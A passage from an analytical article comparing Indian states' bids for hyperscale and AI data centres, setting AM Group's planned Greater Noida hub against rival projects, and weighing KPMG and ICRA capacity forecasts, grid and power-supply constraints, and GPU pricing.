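Telangana's industries minister told The Pioneer that the state beat five others to win HyperVault's campus. Developers encourage this competition by considering several sites at once. *Andhra unveils power roadmap to attract hyperscale data centres in Vizag* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that HyperVault also has a proposal in Visakhapatnam, as do Google, Reliance and the Indian operator CtrlS.

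Andhra Pradesh is the strongest rival to Uttar Pradesh. *AP Unveils Power Roadmap to Support 15GW Data Centre Demand* (Ilyas, 2026) reports that the state is planning a transmission network for more than 15 GW of data centre load by 2034. Planning the network in advance could give developers there a shorter wait for a grid connection than AM Group faces in Greater Noida. Andhra Pradesh is also on the coast, and Google plans submarine cables from Visakhapatnam to Singapore, Australia and Europe. Traffic from Greater Noida has to cross much of India to reach the sea.

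The state's totals should be treated as cautiously as Uttar Pradesh's. Naidu counts ₹32.5 trillion of investment proposals since June 2024, nearly as much as Uttar Pradesh announced at its 2023 summit. His figure includes 303 memoranda worth ₹9.9 trillion that companies had not yet signed when he announced the total.

Renewable energy companies are making proposals similar to AM Group's. In November CleanMax proposed 3 GW of wind and solar and 1 GW of pumped storage for a 2 GW computing park at Kurnool in Andhra Pradesh, and ReNew proposed a ₹670 billion, 1 GW data centre at Anakapalli, according to Makhana Mornings' *The power-system test behind Andhra Pradesh’s new data-centre plans* (2026). CleanMax has a memorandum under which the cloud company Neysa would take half of the park's capacity, but CleanMax has not yet applied for the licence it needs to distribute the power.

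CleanMax's proposed 3 GW of wind and solar looks too small for what the company promises. By the same arithmetic as for AM Group's hub, it would cover only about 0.7 GW of constant load. Still, with this proposal, AM Group's plan is no longer distinctive in combining pumped storage with computing. AM Group's advantage is that Greenko already has a large pumped storage plant running.

Uttar Pradesh is close to potential customers in Delhi, one of the four established markets. Banks, government departments and companies there may want their data nearby.

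Odisha has less of a record in this industry and is catching up by approving projects quickly. Besides Adani's park, it has approved a ₹143 billion centre by HCLTech, which is working with the Indian model developer Sarvam AI, and a 120 MW "sovereign AI" campus by Sentraforge. The Sentraforge plan costs about ₹1.9 billion per megawatt, unusually close to AM Group's ₹2.2 billion.

### Will India need this much?

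KPMG expects India to have 7 to 7.5 GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and demand to reach 16 to 18 GW by the 2035 financial year. India produces about a fifth of the world's data but has only 2 to 3 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Demand is growing as more companies move to cloud services and because rules keep some personal and financial data in the country. KPMG estimates that only 25 to 30 per cent of existing capacity could be upgraded for AI, so most AI computing will need new buildings.

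KPMG's forecast leaves room for AM Group's hub. KPMG expects AI to take up about 55 per cent of India's data centre capacity by 2030, or roughly 4 GW, and the 1 GW hub would be a quarter of that. The projects KPMG counted as in development, about 4.5 GW, would bring the country's total to only 6.4 GW, so reaching the forecast would require some projects that were not yet in the count.

Forecasters with a commercial interest in growth tend to be the most optimistic. KPMG's paper is partly a guide for suppliers who want to sell to data centres, and AirTrunk, which forecasts 10 GW by 2030, is a developer. ICRA, which assesses whether borrowers can repay, expected 2.4 to 2.5 GW by March 2028 and thought developers would take seven to ten years to build another 3 to 3.5 GW. At that pace, the whole industry would add 300 to 500 MW a year, and AM Group's gigawatt would equal two to three years of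 national growth. ICRA used 2025 figures, though, and KPMG's later count suggests the market has since grown faster.

The stronger reason for doubt is the total capacity announced. At full size, the six projects in the table come to about 6 GW, more than the 5.1 to 5.6 GW of growth that KPMG expects by 2030. Digital Connexion, ReNew and the Kurnool park would bring the total to 10 GW. According to Free Press Journal's *AirTrunk Announces $30 Billion Investment To Build 5GW AI-Driven Data Centre Infrastructure* (2026), AirTrunk alone wants to build 5 GW in India by 2030, which would account for nearly all the growth KPMG expects.

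Andhra Pradesh wants to support 15 GW of data centre load by 2034, which is close to KPMG's forecast for the whole country. Either the forecast is far too low or much of the planned load will not arrive. KPMG also calls the transformer shortage a key constraint on construction, so even projects with customers may have to wait for electrical equipment.

Price is another difficulty for AM Group in the Indian market. The government's AI programme offers more than 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised $0.80 an hour, according to KPMG. Each of AM Intelligence's Rubin GPUs would need to earn about $4.40 an hour just to repay a typical loan. Rubin GPUs are much faster than most of the programme's chips, but Indian start-ups and researchers used to the subsidised rate may not be able to pay several times more. AM Group might have to sell to the programme itself or rely on large companies as customers.

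Foreign demand could make the national forecasts less relevant. Meta will use Jamnagar for its global services, and AM Intelligence's first customer is American. If companies abroad cannot find enough power at home, India could fill far more data centre capacity than its own users need. AM Group would then compete with sites in Malaysia, the Gulf and the United States as well as Andhra Pradesh, and its foreign customers could leave if computing became plentiful nearer to them.

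Even if too many data centres have been announced, developers can avoid empty buildings by postponing later phases when they don't find enough tenants. AM Group's later 650 MW would therefore be at more risk than its first 350 MW. The later capacity is due in 2029 and 2030, when Google's next phases and several of the other campuses could also open.
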